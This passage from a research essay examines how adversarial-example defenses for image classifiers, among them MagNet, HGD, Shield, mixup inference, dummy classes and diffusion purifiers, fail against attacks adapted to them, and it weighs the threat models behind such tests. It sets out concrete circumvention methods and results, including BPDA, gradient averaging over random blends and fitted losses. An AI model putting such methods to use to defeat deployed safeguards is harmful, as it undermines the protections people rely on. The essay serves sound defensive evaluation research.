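At the lower limit, HGD lost only one point of accuracy to the attacks. It also protected a classifier it had not been trained with, and classes of image it had never seen. It did this partly by adding its own changes to the images, and the denoised images differed more from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the adversarial images did. Liao and colleagues suggest that HGD makes images easy to classify.

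HGD also won the defense track of a competition that Google Brain organized at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. The organizers tested each team's defense on 5,000 unpublished images against all the teams' attacks, 91 untargeted and 65 targeted. Liao and colleagues averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser. Their normalized score of 0.953 was the highest of 107 teams, and the runner-up scored 0.924.

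The attackers in this competition knew that their images would face defenses, so they were not quite unaware. But each attack was run against every team's defense, which gave its designers little reason to tailor it to any one of them. HGD thus stopped a wide range of attacks designed by people who expected a defense but did not know which one.

Athalye and Carlini reduced HGD's accuracy to 0 per cent in 2018 using a limit of 4/255, the lower of the two that Liao and colleagues had tested. They could also choose which wrong label the classifier gave every time. Part of the difference comes from the strength of the attacks, since Liao and colleagues used one-step and four-step methods that left even the undefended classifier with 14.5 per cent accuracy. But most of it must come from including the denoiser in the search, because HGD had restored accuracy to 75 per cent against images made without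 taking the denoiser into account.

Athalye and Carlini used the same limit against Pixel Deflection, which replaces some pixels with their neighbours at random, and accuracy again fell to 0 per cent. They made the system give a chosen wrong label 97 per cent of the time, and they counted an attack as successful only if that label appeared in nine out of ten runs. Both defenses' inventors had released their code and trained models, so a faulty reimplementation cannot explain these failures, though it might explain MagNet's.

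### Shield at several levels of knowledge

The retest of Shield by Cornelius and colleagues separates the effects of different kinds of attacker knowledge. Shield compresses random patches of each image at different JPEG quality levels and chooses the label by a vote of four networks. Cornelius and colleagues attacked it on 1,000 ImageNet images using PGD with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Each attack targeted the label to which the attacked model gave the lowest probability. JPEG compression and voting have no usable gradient, so the aware attackers used a smooth approximation of JPEG, averaged it over the four quality levels, and replaced the vote with the average of the networks' logits.

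| Attacker | Shield's accuracy (per cent) | Target label reached (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3 | – |
| Unaware of the defense, without the networks' weights | 38.1 | 0 |
| Knows the defense, trains four networks of his own | 21.4 | 0 |
| Knows the defense, has one of the four networks | 20.3 | not given as a number |
| Knows the defense, has all four networks | 1.7 | 64.3 |

Shield lost another 17 points when the attacker knew about the defense but had none of its weights. Attacks using one stolen network worked hardly better than attacks using four networks the attacker had trained himself. The last column shows that attackers without the weights failed when they needed a particular wrong label, but did well when any error was enough.

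Shield's four networks were all retrained versions of one network and had similar weights. Cornelius and colleagues trained four others from scratch, which reduced the success rate of targeted attacks by an attacker with full knowledge from 64.3 to 48.9 per cent. Accuracy under attack was still only 2.2 per cent.

Cornelius also found that Shield's public code mistakenly cropped every image to its centre before classifying it. He noticed because his adversarial images failed against the public code but worked against another implementation with the same compression and models. The original testers did not know about the cropping, so their attacks had not taken it into account. Further experiments showed that it had contributed significantly to the reported robustness. Five of the six researchers who published the retest had also worked on Shield.

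Cornelius and colleagues gave their weaker attackers no access to the running system. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine newer defenses on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, against two attackers who did not have the trained parameters. One attacker trained a substitute network on the classifier's original training data and never queried the defended system. The other sent training images to the defended system and trained a substitute on those images, using the system's answers as labels. The second attacker's network therefore learned to imitate both the classifier and its defense.

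Mahmood and colleagues also measured how much each defense improved accuracy over an undefended system under the same attack. For seven of the nine defenses, the improvement was less than 25 percentage points. By the same measure, HGD's accuracy of 75.1 per cent on images made with another classifier is an improvement of 13.9 points, since the undefended classifier got 61.2 per cent of them right.

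### An aware attack that failed for the wrong reason

Researchers who proposed defenses increasingly tested them with attacks they had designed with the defense in mind. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defenses were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defenses and got past all of them.

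One of them, mixup inference, by Pang and colleagues, blends each image with others before classifying it. The system draws $K$ images $s_k$ from a stored collection and averages the logits of the blends:

$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z\big(\lambda x + (1-\lambda)s_k\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, an attacker's change of 8/255 to a pixel shrinks to 4.8/255 in every blend. Pang and colleagues also expected the other images to move the input away from the small region where the attacker's change works. The version that Tramèr and colleagues tested used 15 stored images whose predicted labels differed from the input's.

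Much of the main text of the mixup paper concerns unaware attackers. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the strongest classifier that Pang and colleagues protected was 42.5 per cent accurate under attack without mixup inference. With mixup inference, it was 63.4 per cent accurate against an unaware attacker and about 57 per cent accurate against their own attack that took the blending into account. For some models, the two attacks gave almost the same result, which Tramèr and colleagues took as a sign that the aware attack did not suit the defense.

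The source code showed that Pang and colleagues had computed several adversarial images separately and then averaged them. If each search fails because the random blending makes its gradients unreliable, averaging the results does not help. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over fresh blends at each of 50 PGD steps. Accuracy fell to 43.9 per cent, leaving only 1.4 of the 20.9 points that the defense had seemed to add against an unaware attacker.

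Tramèr and colleagues consider tests against unaware attackers useful as a check that a defense works at all, and would put them in an appendix. Another of their thirteen cases shows that knowledge alone does not make an attack strong. A set of networks trained to disagree with one another had a reported accuracy of 48.4 per cent against standard ten-step attacks by someone with full access. With no new knowledge of the defense, the attacker reduced accuracy to 26 per cent by tripling the step size, to 10 per cent by running 250 steps, and to 0 by repeating the search and then adding a different kind of attack.

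### Dummy classes and the standard benchmark

Since then many researchers have relied on AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks that needs no tuning. It has full access to the defended network, so it represents a generic attack by an informed attacker. A defense built around "dummy" classes shows how much such an attack can overestimate robustness.

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes the defense, which adds one dummy class for each of a task's $K$ real classes. Training steers adversarial images towards the matching dummy class, so an altered cat tends to be classified as a "dummy cat". The training does not completely separate clean and adversarial images. When the network is in use, a separate step converts "dummy cat" back to "cat".

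Suppose the network gives a cat picture the logits 6 for "cat", 2 for "dummy cat" and 1 for "dog". A standard attack looks for any class that can overtake "cat", and the training has made "dummy cat" the easiest. The attack might end with the logits 3, 5 and 1. It has achieved its aim, because "cat" no longer wins, but the system still answers "cat". To cause an error, the attacker has to satisfy a stricter condition:

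$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i$$

The logits of both the real class $y$ and its dummy $y+K$ must be lower than that of some other class.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, wrote a loss that pushes the image away from both. The weight on the real class is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

and the weight on the dummy class is $1-\alpha$. With $c = 2$, which is close to the best value they found, the two classes get equal weight if their logits are equal. If the real class leads by 0.5, it gets 73 per cent of the weight. The attack therefore always works hardest on whichever of the two is ahead.

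The table compares accuracy under AutoAttack, which takes 4,900 steps, with accuracy under the longer version of the new attack, which takes 1,000. The perturbation limit is 8/255. Each dataset has three rows, one for each method of training on adversarial images that was combined with the dummy classes.

| Dataset | Training method | Clean images | AutoAttack | Fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
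| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 88.81 | 58.61 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 80.65 | 50.18 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency-AT | 89.51 | 57.18 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 70.71 | 25.20 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 56.73 | 27.44 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency-AT | 72.29 | 25.66 | 14.21 |

On CIFAR-10, someone choosing among the three versions by their AutoAttack results would have picked the MART version, which the fitted attack breaks most often. The fitted attack did more damage to that version in three steps than AutoAttack did in its whole run.

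### Results from 2025 and 2026

Tests against unaware attackers are still common for defenses of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP can classify images without further training by choosing the best-fitting caption from a list of class names. Many recent defenses leave the model unchanged and alter the image, or CLIP's internal representation of it, when the model runs.

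*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) states that its attacker optimizes images against the undefended classifier and does not know whether any defense will follow. The paper describes this as the established threat model for such defenses. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) makes the same assumption, which it calls "white-box", and lists three rival defenses that share it, including TTC. The comparisons in these papers therefore rank the defenses by how well they handle images that were not optimized against any of them.

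Attacks designed for such defenses already existed. *ATAC* (2025) proposes a defense that uses altered copies of an image to correct CLIP's representation of it, and tests the defense against two attacks with access to all its components. ATAC corrects the representation only when the copies shift it in similar directions. One of the attacks causes such shifts and makes the corrected answer wrong. The paper also tests TTC on six datasets against an attack designed for it, and reports how much each defense's accuracy falls compared with ordinary PGD.

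Diffusion purifiers, which use an image-generating network to try to remove the attacker's change, have been retested more often. *PurSAMERE* (2026) gives CIFAR-10 results for attacks that go through the purifier using BPDA, which approximates a step that has no usable gradient. One earlier purifier classified 85.9 per cent of clean images correctly and 16.8 per cent of attacked ones. The accuracy of a variant fell from 88.4 to 5.0 per cent. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) reports accuracies of 3.6 and 11.3 per cent under BPDA attacks for SOAP, an older defense that adjusts each image before classifying it.

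An attacker may not even need to know which purifier is in use. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), adversarial images computed against a single stand-in purifier, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, also worked against purifiers that operated quite differently. DiffPure, one of these, visibly altered the images, but the attack still worked. Carlini and Wagner exploited the same weakness in MagNet, whose defender had also hoped that the attacker could not guess which network would clean the image.

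The pattern extends to software agents that read web pages as images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple transformations on 60 pages from web shops. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0 per cent against an attacker unaware of the defense. It fell to 8.3 per cent when the attacker knew about the compression and the testers counted the most damaging of several attacks on each page. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6 to 12.1 per cent. The small sample makes these figures uncertain, but the 95 per cent ranges for the two JPEG results do not overlap. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that most of the language-model defenses they examined also failed against attacks adapted to them.

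Other recent papers assume an aware attacker from the start. *Learning to Verify* (2026) evaluates a detector against adaptive attacks with full access. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) addresses attackers who can only query a system and see its scores. It reports that the leading defense against them was still vulnerable to adaptive tactics, and tests its own replacement under worst-case versions of those tactics. *PurSAMERE* reports 69.1 per cent for its own purifier under a BPDA attack, far above the earlier purifiers in the same comparison. The designers of a defense ran each of these tests themselves, as Pang and colleagues did when they measured 57 per cent for mixup inference.

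## The arguments for assuming a limited attacker, and the replies

Meng and Chen argued that no defense can stop an attacker with full knowledge, and that defenders should aim to stop one who lacks the defense's parameters. Other researchers assume a limited attacker because they believe that real attackers are limited. A third argument is that, in fairness, critics should test a defense only against the attacker its designers had in mind. Each of these arguments has some true premises, but none justifies the attacker in most of the tests described so far, who has every parameter of the classifier but does not know that a defense exists.

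### Whether every classifier has adversarial examples

Meng and Chen give an argument with four steps:

1. MagNet and the classifier behind it together form a new classifier.
2. Any classifier that falls short of human judgement has adversarial examples.
3. An attacker who has all the parameters of the new classifier can find its adversarial examples in the same way as he found those of the old one.
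4. The defender can therefore only make the examples harder to find, by hiding something from the attacker.

MagNet and the classifier do form a new classifier, and the C&W attack on the reformer showed that an attacker with its parameters can find errors. The problem is Meng and Chen's formal definition of an adversarial example, which sets no limit on how far the image may be from a natural one. Under this definition, a classifier without adversarial examples would have to agree with people about almost every possible image, however strange, and Meng and Chen are right that nobody is about to build one. But they also write in the same paper that an adversarial example should look the same to people as the original, and they tested MagNet against attacks that look for small changes. A classifier can make errors on some images without making any on images close to a given one.

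Suppose a program calls a 784-pixel picture "bright" if its average pixel value is above 0.5, and "dark" otherwise. People will disagree with it about many pictures, such as one of a small, brilliant lamp against a black wall. If a picture has an average of 0.3, an attacker who wants the label "bright" has to raise the average by 0.2. The smallest change that does this adds 0.2 to every pixel, and its L2 length is 0.2 × √784 = 5.6, about three times what the C&W attack needed on MNIST. Even an attacker who knows exactly how the program works cannot succeed with a smaller change.

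The same reasoning applies to neural networks. Let $m$ be the lead of the winning logit over the runner-up. Suppose one can prove that the gap between any two logits changes by at most $K$ when the image moves by an L2 distance of 1. Then the label cannot change within a distance of

$$\epsilon = \frac{m}{K}$$

An image with the logits 9, 6 and 2 has a lead of 3, so with $K = 2$ its label is safe up to a distance of 1.5. Researchers call this guarantee a certified bound. It holds against every attacker, including those who use methods not yet invented. However, it is hard to train an accurate network with a small $K$. For an ordinary network, the $K$ that one can prove is usually so large that the guaranteed distance is close to zero.

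Adversarial training offers no such guarantee, but its results also count against the claim that a full-knowledge attacker always succeeds. It trains the classifier on adversarial images that are recomputed throughout training. Meng and Chen called the idea promising, but thought it hard to know which attacks to train on. Yu and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks of this type with full knowledge of them, and the most robust still correctly labelled 39.8 per cent of the images. A stronger attack might lower that figure, but the C&W attack fools an undefended network on practically every image.

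Meng and Chen had good reason to be pessimistic in 2017. Soon afterwards, Athalye and colleagues circumvented seven of the nine defenses they examined from a single machine-learning conference. Meng and Chen put the point cautiously in places, writing that they did not know how to find a robust classifier or whether one existed. That fairly described the field at the time and gives a designer a reason to try something else, but it does not show that hiding the parameters is the only option left.

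One can rescue the argument by dropping the requirement that changes be small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, and point out that many real attackers need not stay close to an original. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, has to get the video past an automatic copyright filter. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, and his viewers will accept this because they want to see the fight. A defense guaranteed only against small changes does little to stop him, and if he also has the filter's parameters, Meng and Chen's pessimism seems justified.

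But in that form the argument also counts against their own remedy. Suppose MagNet has eight autoencoders and secretly picks one for each image. Imagine a second system that runs MagNet with all eight, gives a label only if at least five of them lead to it, and otherwise rejects the image. This system is also a classifier that falls short of human judgement, so by Meng and Chen's reasoning it has adversarial examples. Each of these fools at least five of the eight autoencoders, and so gets past the randomized MagNet with a probability of at least 5/8. Picking an autoencoder in secret can at most make such images hard to find, and Meng and Chen turned to cryptography to explain why it would.

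### Whether a random autoencoder works like a secret key

A cipher uses a secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, and it can be secure even if everyone knows how it works. Meng and Chen describe a good cipher as secure as long as the best attack is to try every key and there are too many keys to try. In MagNet, the autoencoders take the place of the keys. An attacker should fail if he cannot predict which autoencoder will process his image and cannot feasibly find an image that misleads all of them.

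The analogy has the clear merit of following Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of security engineering from 1883 that a system should remain secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to adversarial examples. They think it unreasonable for a designer to assume that a defense's algorithm will stay secret, even if its parameters do. MagNet's grey-box attacker knows the algorithm, as the principle requires, but an unaware attacker does not. A defense that works only against unaware attackers therefore relies on security through obscurity. So even if the analogy held in every respect, it would support only MagNet's grey-box claim.

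Carlini and colleagues also say that the defender must be able to replace a secret easily if it leaks, and that an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. They give the example of a defense that adds a fixed random vector to the network's output. An attacker who knows roughly what the output should be can subtract that from the output he sees to recover the secret.

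Changing a cipher's key makes whatever an attacker learned about the old key useless. MagNet's autoencoders are small and quick to train, but replacing them with others trained in the same way would probably gain a defender nothing. Carlini and Wagner computed their adversarial images on 32 autoencoders of their own, and the images worked against 16 others that the attack had never used.

It is less clear whether an attacker could extract the autoencoders' parameters by sending queries, because nobody seems to have tried it on MagNet. He may not need them, since he could train a substitute on the system's answers, as Hashemi and colleagues did with other defenses. The random choice among the autoencoders is easier to keep secret than their parameters. If MagNet chooses afresh for each image, the attacker cannot learn the choice in advance. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as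 long as the attacker is allowed to know its distribution, and he can then look for an image that works for most of the choices.

For the same reason, the number of keys matters less than it seems. A choice among eight autoencoders is a three-bit key, because $2^3 = 8$. Modern ciphers commonly use 128-bit keys, which allow more than $10^{38}$ possibilities. A defender of MagNet could reply that the attacker does not know the parameters of the eight autoencoders either, so the real key is much longer. The larger of the two MNIST designs has about 300 adjustable parameters, which take up about 9,600 bits if each is stored in 32 bits.

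A long key helps only if an attack on one key is useless against the others. With a good cipher, a key that is wrong by a single bit produces gibberish. Two autoencoders can differ in every parameter and still produce nearly the same picture, because both learned to copy the same images. What counts is the share of keys that a single image can defeat. For an altered image $x'$, let

$$S(x') = \Pr_k\big[\,g_k(x') \text{ is a wrong label}\,\big]$$

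where $g_k$ is the defended classifier with key $k$. The defense is secure if an attacker cannot find any image for which $S$ is large. To compare it with a cipher, one can convert $S$ into bits as $\log_2(1/S)$, since an attacker who guesses a three-bit key succeeds one time in eight.

In Meng and Chen's own test, MagNet failed on about 19 per cent of images computed against one autoencoder, so $S$ was 2.4 bits. It failed on 99 per cent of Carlini and Wagner's images, so $S$ was less than 0.02 bits, even though the defender had twice as many autoencoders. The first value is close to three bits because the attack targeted one autoencoder, and in that case the defender's choice does work a little like a key.

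Other randomized defenses had more possible choices and did no better. The random resizing and padding by Xie and colleagues amounts to a key of nearly 14 bits, and dropout to a far longer one, but attacks that covered many random choices at once got past both almost every time. Randomness in these defenses acts more like noise that the attacker has to overcome than a key that he has to find. The 2026 study of diffusion purifiers suggests that an attacker can sometimes succeed without knowing either the algorithm or the key.

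An essay on the blog Schneier on Security, *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), draws a different comparison with cryptography. Attacks on machine learning are easy, and people often break a defense soon after its publication. The same was true of cryptography in the 1990s, until researchers better understood how attack and defense interact. Cryptographers could then rely on ciphers that had withstood years of attacks by people who knew exactly how they worked. The designer of a randomized defense can borrow the idea of a key, but the defense has no comparable record of withstanding attacks.

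### Whether real attackers know so little

The practical argument is about the attackers a defense is likely to face, whether or not stronger ones are possible. Companies keep their models and defenses confidential, so attackers know little about them, and most attackers have easier methods than computing gradients. Since a defense exists to stop real attackers, a designer may as well test it against an attacker who is limited in the same ways.

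Liu and colleagues make a similar argument for DAFAR, which reconstructs images much as MagNet does. They concentrate on an attacker who has the whole classifier but does not know about the defense, because "confidentiality and product packaging" make it difficult for attackers to get all the information about a model and its defenses. This premise is plausible, but it supports assuming an attacker who lacks some of the information about both. If a product's packaging hides the defense completely, it should also hide at least part of the classifier.

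Liu and colleagues add that they leave the parts of DAFAR out of the threat model because these are plug-ins, which the owner can install or remove without affecting the classifier's performance. That convenience for the owner does not affect what an attacker can find out. They do define an attacker with full knowledge of the defense, but they test the detector, the image repair and the two combined on images from published attacks on the classifier, which anyone unaware of DAFAR could have made.

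The premise that companies keep their defenses confidential also assumes that they have some. *Adversarial Machine Learning -- Industry Perspectives*, a set of interviews from 2020, casts doubt on this. Only six of the organizations interviewed, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts expected common software libraries to be secure against such attacks already, and some organizations left the matter to their machine-learning service provider. A defense in a public library is not confidential, and attackers have good reason to study one that a provider sells to many customers.

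The best figures on what outsiders can access come from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. The table shows the percentage of participants who said that each part of their system was open or closed to outsiders. Not everyone answered every question.

| Part of the system | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
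|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 7.7 | 75.5 |
| Submitting inputs | 39.5 | 48.1 |
| Seeing the model's outputs | 49.1 | 37.0 |

Grosse and colleagues found that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it in only 4.1 per cent of cases. An attack with full access to the classifier requires both. For attacks that do not require the model, the figure was 34.6 per cent. They conclude that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice. They recruited participants through personal contacts and social media, and each participant described a single project, so the percentages may not hold for industry as a whole. The figures also leave out employees and clients, who may have more access than outsiders.

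These results support part of the practical argument, since most outside attackers lack the model's parameters. But the unaware attacker in the tests of MagNet, HGD and DAFAR has the parameters, so he knows more about the classifier than a typical attacker does. The survey did not cover whether outsiders know about defenses, but it found that those who can use a system can usually see its outputs too. An attacker who sees the outputs notices when his images fail, which should be enough to make him suspect a defense.

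The assumption of an unaware attacker fits fairly well when a company puts a private filter in front of a public model, and the attacker downloads the same model without knowing about the filter. Almost half of the survey's participants used third-party models, but they trained them further on their own data, which changes the parameters. The attacker would therefore have an approximate copy of the classifier, and would stay unaware of the filter only until a few of his images had failed.

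Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no case that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, so human experts had to check them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks that have been known for decades.

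This is the strongest evidence for the practical argument, though the method would have missed some of the relevant attacks. The phishing sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. An attacker who runs C&W with a high confidence setting produces inputs that the classifier confidently mislabels, and the experts would never have seen such pages. The incident database has a similar weakness, because companies cannot report attacks they do not notice. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

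They also examined a 2021 phishing contest in which teams tried to get pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on an optimization method. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team submitted first, so using fewer queries may have taken more human time. These attackers computed no gradients, but they knew they were up against a detector and worked to get around it.

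An attacker can also search without gradients. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), the main attack uses gradients to decide which parts of a file to change, then tries many candidate changes. The paper suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same procedure by picking changes at random and keeping the best one, so the gradient mostly saves time. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on interviews with practitioners, reports evidence that some real attackers already use semi-automated methods to commit fraud against machine-learning systems.

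The practical argument, taken to its conclusion, can imply that the defense itself is unnecessary. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns systems that look for intruders in network traffic. It argues that real attackers have no access to the gradients of such a system, that outsiders are not supposed to query it, and that attackers are more likely to make simple changes that require no knowledge of the model. It concludes that most defenses against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) takes a similar position, especially for systems whose models change over time. Benaroch and Farris (2023) extend the doubt to machine learning in general, and suggest that other design choices may reduce the risk without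 the loss of accuracy that defenses bring.

Designers of defenses like MagNet cannot easily use this evidence. If attackers do not compute gradients, then C&W images made for the bare classifier are not a realistic threat, and blocking them protects nobody. If some attackers do compute gradients, they also have the skill to look for a defense in front of the classifier. The practical argument would support a defense tested against methods real attackers use, such as cropped videos and hand-altered phishing pages.

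Apruzzese and colleagues do see value in defenses that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. They reason from costs. Given enough resources any attack will succeed, so a defense should make attacks more expensive, and an attacker will choose the cheapest method that works. One can write down when it pays him to adapt his attack to a defense. Suppose he wants to get $N$ images past it, each success is worth $v$ to him, and adapting costs a fixed amount $c$. If his success rate is $s_u$ with a ready-made attack and $s_a$ with an adapted one, he should adapt when

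$$N \cdot v \cdot (s_a - s_u) > c$$

On MNIST, an unadapted C&W attack got at most 10 per cent of its images past Lu and colleagues' copy of MagNet, while Carlini and Wagner's adapted attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time. If an attacker sends 1,000 images and gains a dollar for each one that gets through, adapting is worthwhile as long as it costs less than about $890. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that this cost has to include the attacker's working time, which may be most of it. But he has to adapt only once, however many images he sends. Adapting also costs less when someone else has done the work, and Carlini and Wagner published the code for their attack on MagNet.

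Under the formula, the practical argument holds when an attacker has only a few images to send or gains little from each, since a defense that stops ready-made attacks may well lead him to choose another target. If the defense protects something valuable, or many companies use it, somebody will find it worthwhile to adapt. Athalye and Carlini have such people in mind when they expect any serious attacker to take a defense into account. They also report that defenses which fail against full-knowledge attackers tend to fail against attackers who don't know the parameters, as MagNet did.

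### Whether it is fair to use an attacker the designers excluded

Security researchers agree that a defense comes with a threat model. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model an integral part of the defense and insist that attacks should stay within it. If designers claim to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack with an L2 change of 1.4 breaks the defense. A successful attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 but exceeds 1.5 in L2 length may teach something useful, but it does not break the defense, because the designers never claimed to stop it.

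A full-knowledge attack should not count against a defense whose designers claimed only to stop an unaware attacker, if the question is whether that claim is true. Athalye and Carlini's attack reduced HGD's accuracy to 0 per cent, but the figures that Liao and colleagues measured with images made for the undefended classifier are still accurate for such images.

However, the argument protects fewer defenses than one might think. Meng and Chen claimed that MagNet would stop both grey-box attackers and attackers unaware of the defense, but Carlini and Wagner broke it as grey-box attackers, and Lu and colleagues broke it as unaware ones. Lu and colleagues used the EAD attack, which has an unusual measure of distance, but their attack still fell within Meng and Chen's claim because Meng and Chen set no limit on distance under any measure.

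The argument also depends on designers stating their threat model clearly. The abstract of the HGD paper gives critics fair grounds for a white-box attack, whatever Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote. The Pixel Deflection paper never states whether the attacker knows about the defense, so Athalye and Carlini had no limit on the attacker's knowledge to respect. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented much of the cycle in which some researchers proposed detectors and others broke them.

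Carlini and colleagues ask critics to respect a defense's threat model, but in the same paper they say there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. These positions are compatible because the first concerns how to test a claim and the second concerns which claims are worth making. Carlini and colleagues also report that Carlini and Wagner, who defined the unaware attacker in their study of the ten detectors, regret not having said clearly there that studying such an attacker is unjustified, and discourage others from citing the study to support doing so.

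Gilmer and colleagues give two tests for whether a threat model is worth using. A designer who makes a claim about security should be able to name at least one convincing real situation in which the attacker is limited in the way the threat model describes, and neither side should always be able to win by practical means. An attacker who knows everything and may change an image as much as he likes will nearly always win, which is essentially Meng and Chen's argument about imperfect classifiers. They responded by limiting what the attacker knows, but they could instead have limited the size of his changes, as researchers who use certified bounds do.

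An unaware attacker makes the defender's task too easy, and Gilmer and colleagues explain why in terms of who moves first. If the attacker's method does not depend on the defense, the attacker's images follow a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples and train a detector to recognize what they have in common. Such a detector can do very well until the attacker computes new images that take it into account. Athalye and Carlini add that many published defenses already stop unaware attackers, so another one adds little. However, a defense can fail even against unaware attackers, as some of the ten detectors and MagNet did.

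Designers who assume an unaware attacker could answer that the threat model their critics prefer is also unrealistic. Gilmer and colleagues describe most of the research on small changes as toy games unconnected to any particular security problem, and the full-knowledge attacker with a limit of 8/255 is part of one of these games. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise finds it unclear how the standard threat model applies to systems in use, where attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

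Carlini and colleagues accept that limiting attackers to small changes does not match real threats well. They defend the limit by arguing that a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, who have more freedom. The full-knowledge and unaware attackers are both artificial, but a good result against the full-knowledge attacker also applies to weaker attackers who make changes of the same size, while one against the unaware attacker applies only to that attacker and others whose images do not depend on the defense.

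Attackers who do not know about a defense do exist for a time. Suppose a website has stored millions of pictures, some of which people altered years ago to get past its old filter. If the website runs a new defense over the stored pictures, those people cannot respond, because their images are already finished. Gilmer and colleagues refer to earlier work by Biggio and others that calls this a reactive defense, one that adapts to attacks already under way. Here a designer could honestly claim to stop an unaware attacker, and images made for the old classifier would be the right test. The claim would cover the stored pictures, but not those people upload after noticing the new filter.

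## What a result against an unaware attacker can show

If a designer claims only that a defense stops unaware attackers, a test against such attackers checks that claim directly. But most readers of a defense paper want to know how accurate the system will be against attackers who know about the defense. A test against unaware attackers gives only an upper limit on that accuracy.

### Three sets of attacks

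Think of an attack as a procedure that takes an image, along with whatever the attacker knows, and returns an altered image within the limits of the threat model. Let $A_u$ be the set of attacks open to the unaware attacker, $A_g$ the set open to the grey-box attacker and $A_f$ the set open to the full-knowledge attacker. Someone who knows about a defense can still run any attack that he could have run without knowing about it, so

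$$A_u \subseteq A_g \subseteq A_f$$

With $s_a(x_i)$ as before (1 if the defense holds, 0 if attack $a$ succeeds on image $x_i$), the defended accuracy against attacker $k$ is the worst case over his set:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a \in A_k} s_a(x_i)$$

A minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so $R_f \le R_g \le R_u$.

Suppose the unaware attacker succeeds on images 1 and 2 out of ten, so $R_u$ is 80 per cent. The grey-box attacker can also train a copy of the defense, which lets him succeed on images 2 to 5. He can still use the old attack on image 1, so $R_g$ is 50 per cent. These inequalities imply Carlini and Wagner's rule that if a defense fails the unaware test, it also fails the other two.

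The argument requires that the three attackers differ only in what they know about the defense, so they must have the same access to the classifier, the same limit on changes to the image and the same number of attempts. $A_u$ must also contain only procedures that someone could devise without knowing about the defense. Otherwise it would include a program that happens to print the images that fool MagNet, and the unaware attacker would be as dangerous as the full-knowledge one.

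Taking the minimum for each image is generous to the unaware attacker. He cannot tell which of his attacks will work, so he achieves $R_u$ only if he sends the result of every attack. A designer may reasonably also report the figure for the best single attack, as long as readers can tell the two apart.

### The measured figure is higher still

Nobody can run every attack in $A_u$. Testers run a small collection of them, and the accuracy they measure, $M_u$, is the worst case over that collection alone. It can therefore only be too high:

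$$R_f \le R_g \le R_u \le M_u$$

The EAD attack on MagNet shows how large the gap between $R_u$ and $M_u$ can be. On MNIST, the copy of MagNet that Lu and colleagues trained had a defended accuracy of about 90 per cent in the C&W tests, which fell to about 10 per cent when EAD was added. The inequalities imply, without a grey-box test, that its accuracy against grey-box and full-knowledge attackers is also at most about 10 per cent.

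Sometimes a table of results is enough to show that a figure is not the worst case. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen report that MagNet handled 76.3 per cent of images from the iterative L2 attack with a limit of 0.25, and 83.3 per cent with a limit of 0.5. But every image within 0.25 of the original is also within 0.5, so an attacker with the larger limit can do at least as well. MagNet's worst-case figure at 0.5 is therefore at most 76.3 per cent. Carlini and colleagues consider an attack probably flawed if it succeeds less often when it is allowed to change the image more. Tests of a defense with a detector are prone to this flaw, because an attacker who doesn't know about the detector has no reason to keep his changes small.

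### Failing and passing

Failure against an unaware attacker is conclusive for the version of the defense tested, but a pass shows only that the defense withstood a few attacks out of a very large set.

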